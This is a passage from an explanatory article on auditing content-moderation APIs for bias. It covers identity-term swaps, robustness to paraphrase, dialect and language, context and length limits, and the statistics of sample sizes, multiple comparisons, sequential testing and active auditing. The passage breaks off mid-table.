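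Some of the terms are poor matches too. "Straight" has several other meanings, "Arabic" is a language but is paired with "Christian", a religion, and replacing "Latina" with "white woman" adds a word. An auditor can ask people to read both versions without seeing the scores, then drop any pair in which they find one version odd or more hateful. Swapping unrelated words, such as "tall" for "short", would show how much scores change when any word is replaced.

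The choice of the dominant term can also hide bias. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) ran the same Jigsaw templates through OpenAI's service and divided each group's FPR by the FPR for all sentences. The ratio was 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for "straight" terms, but 0.1 or less for every other group. OpenAI had trained an earlier model on similar templates, and this seems to have worked for most groups but not for sexual orientation.

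On the same templates, harmless sentences with LGBT terms had a median OpenAI score 2.26 times the overall median, compared with 2.55 times for those with straight terms. Subtracting one group's score from the other's would therefore show little or no bias against LGBT people, even though sentences about either group scored much higher than the rest. This may partly explain why OpenAI's service appeared least biased in the swap test. An auditor can detect such a shared increase by adding a version of each sentence that names no group.

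### Opposite verdicts on OpenAI

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, reached the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. They compared its service with Perspective, Google's text moderation and an API from the AI company Clarifai, and found that OpenAI's had the largest gaps between groups. They treated a comment as unsafe if any category scored at least 0.5, except for OpenAI, where they used the service's own true-or-false flag.

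Hartmann and colleagues took most of their comments from the Civil Comments collection and kept only those that mentioned a single group. They compared comments about the group they considered the majority with comments about all the others combined. They treated men as the majority for gender, white people for ethnicity and heterosexual people for sexual orientation. For disability, they chose physical disability, so that result compares kinds of disability and does not show how the services treat disabled people in general. They also collected 1,147 comments from left-leaning and right-leaning political forums on Reddit.

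OpenAI's demographic parity gap was 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. The other services also had their largest gaps for sexual orientation. In comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's gap rose to 0.104 for ethnicity and fell to 0.035 for gender. These comments were different from the single-group ones, so the change may come from their content rather than from the combination of groups.

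Achara and Chhabra take the absolute value of each gap, so the figures don't show which group OpenAI flagged more often. They also don't show how much of the gap comes from errors. If 25 per cent of the comments about gay people and 15 per cent of those about heterosexual people were toxic, a classifier that made no errors would still have a gap of 0.10. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this effect by balancing harmful and harmless comments within each group, but Achara and Chhabra don't describe doing this.

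They calculated conditional statistical parity, using another model to pick out comments that portray a group negatively. This covered 67.3 per cent of the comments. It doesn't solve the problem, because a comment can portray a group negatively without being toxic. The dataset already had toxicity labels, so they could have calculated each group's error rates.

Google's gaps were close to zero, but mainly because it called far more comments unsafe than the other services did. A service that flags nearly everything flags nearly the same share of comments for every group. Achara and Chhabra's baseline, which labels comments at random, also does well on this measure. When they raised the threshold to 0.7, Google's gaps grew and Perspective's shrank.

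The two audits therefore disagree about OpenAI mostly because they measured different things. Hartmann and colleagues called it the least biased service based on the swap test, which compares scores for matching sentences. Achara and Chhabra compared the shares flagged in different sets of comments, which may not have been equally toxic. The audits may also have tested different versions, since Hartmann and colleagues list "text-moderation-001" and Achara and Chhabra name "text-moderation-007".

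The audits agree more closely on the data they share than their conclusions suggest. In Hartmann and colleagues' Civil Comments results, OpenAI's pinned AUC ranged from 0.72 for LGBTQIA+ people to 0.87 for Latinx people. That 15-point spread is larger than Amazon's (11) or Perspective's (12), and the lowest figure is for the same group that had the largest gap in Achara and Chhabra's test. OpenAI's older models probably had a problem with comments about sexual orientation, and short template sentences made it look smaller than it was. Google's service looks fair only when measured by demographic parity.

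### Wider comparisons and newer models

Proebsting and colleagues presented their full study in November 2025. It covers nine groups and five services: Perspective, Google, OpenAI, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's general model Claude with a moderation prompt. They used about 544,000 comments and other short texts, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

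Their main measure is again a group's FPR divided by the overall FPR. This ratio can reveal a disparity when both rates are small, but it can also make a minor problem look worse than a major one. OpenAI's ratio for longer texts about men was 5.05, but its overall FPR on longer texts was 3 per cent, so it wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of the texts about men. Llama Guard's ratio for short texts about white people was 2.33, but its overall FPR was 20 per cent, so it wrongly flagged nearly half of them. An auditor should report the rates alongside the ratios.

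The figure for men may also reflect violent plots more than references to men. Most of the false positives that Proebsting and colleagues read in the longer texts involved violence, and summaries of action films could easily account for a high ratio.

To separate such influences, they fitted a statistical model that predicts false flags from the groups a text mentions, its length, its source and whether it contains a slur. With the other factors held constant, mentioning a non-Christian religion roughly tripled the odds that OpenAI would wrongly flag a text. Mentioning Christianity raised the odds by about a quarter and mentioning LGBT people by about two thirds, while mentioning straight people made no clear difference. Texts about non-Christian religions were more likely to get false flags or higher scores at all five services.

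Some of these false positives may have been correct decisions. The team read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from the short texts. Of these, 42 concerned politics and 23 contained biased speech against a group, but the original annotators had labelled all 50 as acceptable. If annotators labelled biased speech as acceptable more often in texts about Muslims or Jews, part of the measured bias comes from their labels.

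In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model, Mistral's moderation service, Perspective and four general-purpose language models. They built sentences such as "All [group] are criminals" by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to act. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences. With positive and neutral sentences added, the total across all groups exceeded 1.3 million.

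OpenAI's average score for the hateful sentences was 0.814 when they were about Christians and 0.417 when they were about "woke people". Perspective's averages were 0.588 and 0.508. Fasching and Lelkes treat such differences as inconsistent protection, but hate speech policies usually protect religion and not political outlook, so OpenAI's larger gap may reflect its policy. An auditor has to check which groups the provider promises to protect before calling such a gap unfair.

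OpenAI seemed to use the same cut-off, about 0.40, for every group, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cut-off for classifying a sentence as hateful varied between groups. Using the same cut-off doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the scores can still differ between groups.

On positive sentences without slurs, OpenAI's average score was below 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for Perspective. On positive sentences containing racial slurs against Black people, OpenAI's scores were also low, from 0.018 to 0.142, while Claude's were between 0.855 and 0.998. Neither set of scores is clearly wrong, because a sentence like "All [slur] are great people" could be friendly from a member of the group and insulting from anyone else.

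These results suggest that OpenAI's current model rarely flags harmless template sentences, but the company has trained on such templates before, and real comments are harder to classify. Achara and Chhabra have published their code and data, so an auditor could run the same comments through omni-moderation and use the toxicity labels to calculate the FPR and FNR for each group. This would show whether the gap for sexual orientation remains and how much of it consists of errors.

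## Testing whether verdicts survive changes of wording, dialect and language

A robustness test changes a sentence's wording, dialect or language while keeping its meaning. A classifier is robust if its verdict stays the same. An identity-term swap differs from this test because it changes the group the sentence mentions and keeps the rest of the wording.

A classifier that never flags anything is perfectly robust but misses every threat, so robustness should be measured separately from accuracy. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), a study of language models as judges of toxicity, separately measures agreement with human labels, stability across languages and stability across dialects.

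A lack of robustness implies errors, because two versions of a text that mean the same thing have the same correct label. If their verdicts differ, one must be wrong. If 12 per cent of pairs get different verdicts, the error rates on the two versions must add up to at least 12 per cent, an average of at least 6 per cent. An auditor can work out this minimum without labelling any texts.

### Counting changed verdicts

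Suppose an auditor rewrites 1,000 comments without changing their meaning and sends both versions to two services:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 240 | 260 |
| Flagged, then passed | 60 | 40 |
| Passed, then flagged | 60 | 0 |
| Passed both times | 640 | 700 |
| Change in the share flagged | 0 points | 4 points |
| Verdicts that flipped | 12% | 4% |

Service 1 flagged 300 comments both before and after the rewriting, so its average didn't change. But its verdict changed on 120 comments: 60 were newly flagged and 60 were no longer flagged. Service 2 looks worse by the average, although its verdicts were three times as stable.

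Achara and Chhabra count each unsafe verdict as 1 and each safe verdict as 0, and define robustness error as the difference between the mean verdicts before and after the rewriting. By this formula, Service 1 has an error of zero.

The auditor should report the flip rate separately for each direction, because a flip from flagged to passed lets harmful content through and the reverse silences someone. Service 1 passed 20 per cent of the comments it had first flagged, and flagged 9 per cent of those it had first passed. The auditor should also report how far the scores moved, because at a threshold of 0.5 the flip rate includes a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.95 to 0.55.

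### Back-translation and paraphrase

Achara and Chhabra rewrote their comments in two ways. In back-translation, they had software translate one randomly chosen sentence of each comment into German and back into English. For the other test, they had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the text. They ran both tests on their four sets of Jigsaw comments and their political comments from Reddit. The table gives the lowest and highest robustness error for each service across the five sets:

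| Service | Back-translation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.7–5.7% | 20.1–31.8% |
| Perspective | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3–14.4% |
| Google | 2.8–6.4% | 8.8–17.4% |
| Clarifai | 1.7–2.9% | 5.4–12.8% |

Back-translation made little difference, perhaps because it altered only one sentence per comment. Paraphrasing changed many more verdicts, mostly from unsafe to safe. Of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had flagged, it still flagged only 35 per cent after the paraphrase. This 65 per cent flip rate is much higher than the table's 20 per cent because it covers only flagged comments, while the table covers all comments. At Google, verdicts flipped in both directions at similar rates. If the table follows the formula, some of Google's flips cancelled out, and its figures understate how unstable its verdicts were.

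Some of these flips may have been correct, because a paraphrase can remove the harm. Achara and Chhabra checked harmful comments by hand and found that paraphrasing had made 19 of 200 from Jigsaw and 16 of 100 from Reddit harmless.

This check lets auditors correct the flip rate. For example, of 100 harmful Reddit comments that OpenAI's service flagged, it passed 65 after the paraphrase. If the paraphrase had made 16 of the 100 harmless and the service passed all 16, the other 49 flips were mistakes, so it missed 49 of the 84 comments that were still harmful, or 58 per cent. But if the 16 harmless ones were all among the 35 it still flagged, it missed 65 of the 84, or 77 per cent. The corrected rate lies between these figures. With only 100 comments checked, the true share that became harmless could easily be anywhere from 10 to 24 per cent, which would put the lower figure between 54 and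 61 per cent.

The correction assumes that the comments OpenAI flagged were harmful before paraphrasing, and that paraphrasing softened them as often as it softened the comments in the manual check. An auditor can avoid the second assumption by manually checking a sample of the comments whose verdicts changed.

Paraphrasing can also make a comment milder without making it harmless. Achara and Chhabra didn't ask GPT-3.5 Turbo to keep the tone, and its paraphrases often replaced insults with politer words. One turned an insult into a compliment. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, so a lower score for a politer comment may be right. In a stricter test, auditors would ask people which version is ruder, without telling them which is the original, and keep only the pairs they judge equally rude.

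The result is most relevant to text that has passed through a writing assistant, and to AI developers who paraphrase their training data. It is less informative about how scores vary when people word the same insult differently. Average-case tests like these also don't show the most a determined adversary could do. OpenAI has since replaced the model that Achara and Chhabra tested, but they suggest rerunning their pairs of comments on newer models.

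### African-American English

African-American English has its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives the example "She at the library studying", which in standard American English would be "She is at the library studying". A robust classifier should give both sentences the same verdict.

Researchers have known since at least 2019 that many classifiers don't treat African-American English the same as other English. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found that common hate speech datasets linked features of the dialect with toxicity. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. When Sap's team told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive, so at least part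 of the problem came from the labels.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different annotators. Its toxicity scores for African-American English were closer to white annotators' ratings than to Black annotators'. For posts attacking Black people, its scores correlated only weakly with annotators' ratings, at 0.29 for annotators who held more racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who held fewer.

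HateCheck doesn't cover dialects, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. Resende, Nery and colleagues tested Perspective directly in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024). Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, so neither sentence would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The pair also doesn't isolate dialect, because the second sentence has an unusual spelling as well as a different pronunciation.

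They also searched 500 tweets for expressions from a dictionary of African-American English with more than 1,800 entries. Among tweets with none of these expressions, the top fifth scored at least about 0.25. Among tweets with one or more, the top fifth scored at least about 0.55, so a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged more than a fifth of them. They repeated their experiments without texts containing swear words and found no significant difference, which makes swearing a less likely explanation for the bias. The bias was weaker in transcripts of spoken interviews.

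The dictionary is a doubtful marker of dialect, though. In the interviews, Black speakers averaged 0.96 listed expressions per sentence, and white speakers from Ohio averaged 0.97. The list probably includes many words that everybody uses, and a longer tweet is more likely to contain one. The tweets also had no toxicity labels, so the study can't show how many of the high scores were mistakes.

Ghimire's test has a similar weakness. He ran 10,000 tweets in each dialect through toxic-bert, an open-weight model trained on comments that Jigsaw released. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African-American English and 0.15 for standard English. But the median for African-American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with very high scores pulled up the average. Some of those tweets may have been abusive. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 were harmless, and he relied on another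 model to identify the dialect, as he acknowledges.

Pairs of texts with the same content would give clearer evidence. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. Some of the African-American English versions came from translation software and others from human writers. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4 per cent less accurately when the texts were in African-American English.

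An auditor of a moderation API could use the same design. Translation software may exaggerate a dialect or use it wrongly, so speakers of the dialect should check its output. If human-written pairs show the same gap, the translation probably didn't cause it. But pairs show only how the classifier reacts to dialect when everything else is equal. To estimate how often it wrongly flags Black users' posts on a real platform, the auditor would also need labelled posts by those users.

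### German tweets and their English translations

In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than the same text in English. They machine-translated about 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations.

Translation software might have softened the tweets by leaving out slang and swear words. To test this, the researchers also translated Italian tweets into English, which barely changed the scores. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Softening can't explain that result, because the same software produced both versions.

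The pattern of the scores also suggests a fault in the model. In a separate sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, the ten most common scores, rounded to eight decimal places, made up more than 10 per cent of all scores. In other countries, each score made up only a negligible share. Nogara and colleagues found similar clusters in German Wikipedia summaries but not in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese ones. They found no link to letters such as "ä" or to particular words, and could not identify the cause. Auditors can check for repeated scores in any service that returns enough decimal places, without labels or translations.

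For a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the median difference between the German and English scores was 0.085. Lee, in *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, describes the German scores as 8.5 per cent higher, but 0.085 is a difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the English scores were close to zero. Lee also reports that the default threshold would lead to four times as much moderation in German, but that figure is roughly the median over many thresholds. Nogara and colleagues report a tenfold increase at the recommended threshold of 0.7.

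They also report that the bias grew with toxicity, citing a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the gap between its two scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the gap is almost equal to the German score and the two are bound to correlate.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show how many of the German tweets deserved removal, or whether Perspective ranked them correctly. If the ranking was correct, a platform could have reduced the problem with a higher threshold for German. Researchers who used one threshold to compare countries may have concluded that German users were ruder when the difference came from a fault in the model.

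### Mixed languages and comparisons across many

Multilingual people often mix languages in one sentence, and this is common among Indian users. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective scored a short English sentence 0.97 with a strong English insult in it, but only 0.10 with the equivalent Hindi insult. The rest of the sentence was in English both times, so this tests mixed language rather than Hindi alone. An auditor should try such sentences under each language code the service accepts, since the result may depend on which code the deployer sends.

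Ghosh and colleagues also searched for such words systematically. From 73 million tweets in seven countries, they picked words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They put each word into 33 template sentences to test whether the word itself raised the score, and asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Words such as "muslim" raised the scores of many sentences, while some local slurs had little effect. However, raters in Nigeria found some supposedly harmless words more offensive than the researchers had expected.

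This method can find a slur that Perspective doesn't recognise only if people often use it alongside words that Perspective does recognise. A slur that appears mainly in low-scoring tweets would never reach the list, so an auditor should also ask local speakers for words to test.

The newest comparison covers more languages but no closed service. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using harmful sentences and similar harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

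Sabadin and colleagues warn that measuring only false positives can make a badly served language look fairly treated. A classifier that doesn't work in a language may flag nothing written in it, which produces a false positive rate of zero but leaves that language's speakers unprotected.

They also warn that the measured gap between the best and worst languages tends to be larger than the true gap. Suppose a service has a false positive rate of exactly 10 per cent in each of eleven languages, and an auditor tests 100 harmless texts in each. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be 9 or 10 points apart. With 1,000 texts per language, the expected gap falls to about 3 points. An auditor should compare the measured gap with the gap expected by chance, not with zero.

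### Missing context

The same words can mean different things in different contexts, and a good moderator's verdict should change with the meaning. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could be part of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Perspective scores only the text, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

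This limits how accurate any text-only classifier can be. If 30 per cent of the people who send a message mean harm, a service that always flags it is wrong 70 per cent of the time, and one that never flags it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. No threshold can bring the error for that message below 30 per cent.

Playful insults cause the same difficulty. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a sign of closeness, and a reader who sees only one tweet may think it is hostile.

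An auditor can measure how much context matters by having one group of people label messages without it and another label the same messages with the conversation and some information about the sender. If the majority label changes for 5 per cent of messages, context matters for about that share, provided the change exceeds the normal disagreement between two groups of annotators. The result will depend on the platform, since replies in a private chat probably rely on context more than comments under a news article do.

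Some deployers may send earlier messages along with the new one for context. The score then covers all of them, so a calm reply to an abusive message could get a high score. The auditor can detect this by scoring the earlier message alone, the reply alone and both together.

### Long texts

A service may also accept more text than it scores. Talas and Hutchings discovered this while studying song lyrics on a hacking forum for *Hacker's Paradise*. Perspective accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes but processed only the first 501 characters. They reported this to Google. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's published documentation doesn't mention the 501-character limit.

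Most ordinary comments are short enough for Perspective to have scored in full. The comments that Hartmann and colleagues took from Civil Comments average 48 words, or roughly 280 characters. But a 300-word comment has about 1,700 characters, and Perspective would have scored less than a third of it. Researchers who sent it whole web pages or long chatbot answers were measuring only the opening lines, and a test set of short sentences would not have revealed this.

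An auditor can look for such a limit using only harmless text, by changing the last word of longer and longer passages. If the change no longer affects the score beyond a certain length, the service is probably ignoring the text past that point.

Deployers can get around a length limit by splitting long texts into pieces and using the highest score, but this increases false positives, just as taking the highest of many category scores does. Splitting can also separate a quoted insult from the sentence that condemns it.

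## Deciding how many queries to make

Small samples can show gaps that are due only to chance, as in the comparison of eleven languages. Before sending the first query, an auditor can calculate how many texts a comparison needs.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose a service wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless texts about group A and 15 per cent of those about group B. An auditor tests n harmless texts about each group. A measured FPR varies between samples with a variance of FPR × (1 − FPR)/n, and the variances of the two groups add up. The 95 per cent margin of error for the gap, m, is 1.96 times the square root of the total, which gives:

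n = 1.96² × [FPR(A) × (1 − FPR(A)) + FPR(B) × (1 − FPR(B))] / m²

For a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor needs n = 3.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0004, or about 2,090 harmless texts per group. The auditor could then report a gap of 5 points, plus or minus 2. Halving the margin to 1 point would take four times as many texts.

Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit included 200 harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. With 200 texts in each of two groups and the rates above, the margin is about 6.5 points. That sample is large enough to confirm Google's extreme result but too small to rank groups whose rates differ by a few points.

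The same formula works for FNRs, using harmful texts. Estimates of rates near 50 per cent vary the most, so comparing FNRs of 50 and 55 per cent with a 2-point margin takes about 4,780 harmful texts per group. At the rate of hate in *HateDay*, an auditor would have to label about 680,000 random tweets to find that many, even if all the hate concerned one group.

Showing that a gap exists takes fewer texts than measuring it precisely. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for showing that a gap exists. It replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, and replaces the margin of error with the expected gap minus the largest gap the auditor would tolerate. If the expected gap is 5 points, the auditor needs about 680 harmless texts per group when tolerating no gap, and about 1,900 when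 tolerating a gap of 2 points.

Both formulas need a guess at the error rates, which can come from an earlier audit or a small pilot. They also assume that the texts are independent, but sentences from the same template are not. Suppose an auditor makes 2,090 sentences from 100 templates, about 21 from each, and the verdicts within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 times as large, so the sentences give about as much precision as 420 independent ones. Adding templates therefore improves precision more than inserting more names into existing ones.

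Identity-term swaps can reduce the number of queries because both groups get the same sentences. Suppose that when A is changed to B, 8 per cent of all sentences go from passed to flagged and 3 per cent go from flagged to passed. The gap is again 5 points, but the variance per pair is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075, about half the earlier 0.2175. About 1,030 independent pairs give a margin of 2 points.

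### Several groups

An auditor who makes eight comparisons has eight chances of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent false-alarm rate equally among the comparisons, leaving 0.625 per cent for each. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.73, and the number of harmless texts needed per group rises from 2,090 to about 4,065. Comparing eight groups with one reference group would take about 36,600 texts.

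A simple random sample would need to be much larger. If 2 per cent of harmless comments mention disabled people, the auditor would have to draw about 203,000 to get 4,065 that do. Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a chosen number at random from each group. The auditor has to know which group each text concerns before drawing it, and must weight each group by its real share when calculating an overall error rate.

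Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient split gives each group a share of the sample proportional to the standard deviation of its results. Compared with equal groups, this saves less than 1 per cent of the queries when the FPRs are 10 and 15 per cent. When they are 1 and 15 per cent, the best split is about 22 to 78 and saves 24 per cent.

### Time and money

The table applies the limits and prices given earlier to a million comments of 280 characters, sent one at a time. The figures for Amazon, Google and Perspective date from 2024, and Microsoft's price from 2023.

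| Service | Limit | Time for a million queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, lowest tier | 5,000 a day | 200 days | Free |
| OpenAI, highest tier | 5,000 a minute | 3.3 hours | Free |
| Azure AI Content Safety, paid | 1,000 per 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | $750 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 20 a second | 14 hours | About $280 |
| Google Cloud | 10 a second | 28 hours | About $1,400 |
| Perspective | 1 a second | 11.6 days | Free |

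Most fairness comparisons need fewer than a million queries. The two-group comparison above needs about 4,180, which would take 70 minutes at one query per second and cost about $6 at Google's 2024 price. Explaining individual scores takes far more queries, because the auditor sends each text many times with different words hidden. For that part of the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues had to query Perspective and Microsoft's old service continuously for two weeks.

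Labels usually cost more than queries. If three people label each of the 4,180 comments and take 20 seconds each time, the work takes about 70 hours. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore try to reduce the number of labels before reducing the number of queries.

### Many overlapping subgroups

Auditors may also want to test combinations of groups, such as Muslim women or older gay men. If they run independent tests on 48 subgroups, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they have about a 91 per cent chance of at least one false alarm for a perfectly fair service.

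In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) certify a subgroup when they conclude that the model performs well enough for it, and flag the subgroup when they conclude that the model doesn't. They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag, so they set a stricter standard for certificates.

For certificates, the auditor calculates margins of error that hold for all subgroups at once, using a method called the bootstrap:

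1. From the audit results, draw a new sample of the same size with replacement, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each subgroup, calculate how far the gap has moved from its original value, and scale the movement for the subgroup's size.
3. Record the largest movement, and repeat the process several hundred times.
4. Use the 95th percentile of these largest movements to set every subgroup's margin.

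A text about Muslim women counts towards the results for Muslims, women and Muslim women in every new sample. The method therefore accounts for overlap between subgroups, unlike the Bonferroni correction.

When flagging subgroups, Cherian and Candès limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each subgroup, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true gap were within the tolerance. With eight subgroups and a limit of 10 per cent, the cut-off is 0.0125 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.0125 for each larger one. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below its cut-off, and flags that subgroup and all those before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.21, the auditor flags four subgroups, while a Bonferroni correction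 at 10 per cent would flag only two.

Cherian and Candès applied the method to 6,781 records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with an FPR at least 5 points above average. They flagged nearly every subgroup aged under 25. Among African-American defendants, the high FPRs were concentrated in the young, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

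The guarantees require a random sample of independent cases and hold only approximately in small samples. In simulations with 200 cases, margins designed to all hold at once 90 per cent of the time did so in 81 to 87 per cent of trials. With 1,600 cases, the figure was 88 to 91 per cent. The limit on false flags has been proved only for some situations, such as yes-or-no verdicts compared with a target set in advance. Cherian and Candès expect it to hold more widely, and it did in their tests.

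*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a test that adapts to the size of each subgroup, because fixed cut-offs ignore the large sampling errors in small subgroups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a method that limits the share of false flags and has separate tests for whether a gap equals a set value and whether it stays within a tolerance.

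### Stopping early

An auditor may see a large gap long before making all the planned queries. But stopping as soon as an ordinary test gives a significant result invalidates the test. Checking ten times at equal intervals raises the risk of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 per cent.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that the auditor can check after every answer. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the service is unfair. In each round, the auditor sends one harmless text about group A and one about group B. Suppose the gambler stakes 20 per cent of the money on B having the higher FPR. The money grows by 20 per cent if the service flags only the text about B, shrinks by 20 per cent if it flags only the text about A, and stays the same if it treats both alike.

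If both groups have the same FPR, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can stop and report unfairness as soon as the gambler's money reaches $20, with a false alarm risk of at most 5 per cent however often they check. After each round, a formula adjusts the stake and its direction using only earlier answers.

Smaller gaps take many more queries to detect. With FPRs of 10 and 15 per cent, a test that used the best stake from the start would need about 520 pairs on average. With FPRs of 10 and 40 per cent, it would need about 30. Real audits take longer because the formula has to estimate the best stake from the data. An auditor who wants to ignore gaps below 2 points can subtract a tolerance in each round, but the test then takes longer to detect a 5-point gap.

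Chugg and colleagues tried the test on credit, census and insurance data. It usually needed fewer cases than an ordinary test repeated with a correction for the extra checks. Without the correction, the repeated test sometimes needed fewer cases, but only when its false alarm rate was above 50 per cent.

The betting test doesn't need a fixed sample size, but it needs randomly sampled texts from each group. If some texts are more likely to enter the sample than others, the auditor has to know or estimate those probabilities and reweight the results, which slows the test down. An auditor who works through a dataset in its original order could get a false alarm if the first few hundred comments came from one heated discussion.

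Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the gap, because the auditor is most likely to stop after a run of results that point the same way. An auditor who wants to publish the size of the gap should continue to the planned sample size or use a margin of error designed for repeated checks.

### Choosing the most informative texts

An auditor can also save queries by choosing texts whose scores would reveal the most. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues do this with a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). It estimates the difference between two groups' AUCs from a pool of about 50,000 texts with known groups and labels:

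1. The auditor queries one text from each combination of group and label, four in all.
2. The auditor trains two surrogate models, based on the small open language model BERT, to reproduce the scores received so far to within 0.01. One surrogate makes the AUC gap across the pool as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two values, and their midpoint is the estimate.
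3. The auditor has both surrogates score texts that the service hasn't yet seen, and sends the 16 on which they disagree most. If one surrogate gives a comment 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the real score will contradict at least one of them. Extra weights keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the pool.
4. The auditor retrains the surrogates with the new scores and repeats the process until the two gaps are close enough together or the budget runs out.

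Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two models. One was a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased by changing some of its training labels, which created an AUC gap of about 0.14. They tested it on Civil Comments. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They compared how well it ranked men and women when identifying professors, and the gap was between 0.02 and 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below 0.02:

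| Method | Civil Comments | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 340 |
| Surrogates with stratified random queries | 457 | 512 |
| Stratified sampling alone | 5,956 | 1,748 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on Civil Comments and 5 times fewer on the biographies. Most of the saving came from the surrogates, which reduced the number of queries from 5,956 to 457 even when the queries were chosen at random. The factor of 41 is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for stratified sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

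The Civil Comments test was unusually favourable because the biased classifier had a large gap and was itself a version of BERT, which made it easy for the surrogates to imitate. The biographies are a more realistic test, but 0.02 is a lenient target there because the gap was only 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who sent no queries and guessed that there was no gap would have been wrong by only that much.

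Hartmann and colleagues could also measure the error directly because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on the range between the two surrogates. That range contained the true gap in 95 per cent of rounds on Civil Comments, but in only 33 per cent on the biographies. The misses were usually smaller than 0.02, but that could be most of the gap. The range is only a rough guide when the surrogates are a poor match for the audited model. No strategy beats random sampling when the model could produce any pattern of answers.

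BAFA may save little time or money on moderation APIs. It took about 40 seconds of computing per query on Civil Comments, so 144 queries would take about 95 minutes. Sending 5,956 queries at one a second takes 99 minutes, and at Amazon's 2024 price the extra queries would cost less than $2. BAFA also needs labels for the entire pool, while simple random sampling needs them only for the texts sent. If the auditor had to pay for 44,000 more labels to avoid 5,800 queries, the labels would cost more than the queries. BAFA is more useful when labels already exist and queries are expensive or strictly limited.

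### Pooling results from several auditors

If no single organisation has enough texts, several can share the work, but they may not be allowed to share private posts. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues introduced Auditopus, a method in which auditors exchange only counts, in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (October 2026). Each auditor reports how many texts about each group it has sent and how many the model flagged.

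The auditors have to add up the counts instead of averaging their gaps. Suppose a newspaper and a forum audit the same service:

| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
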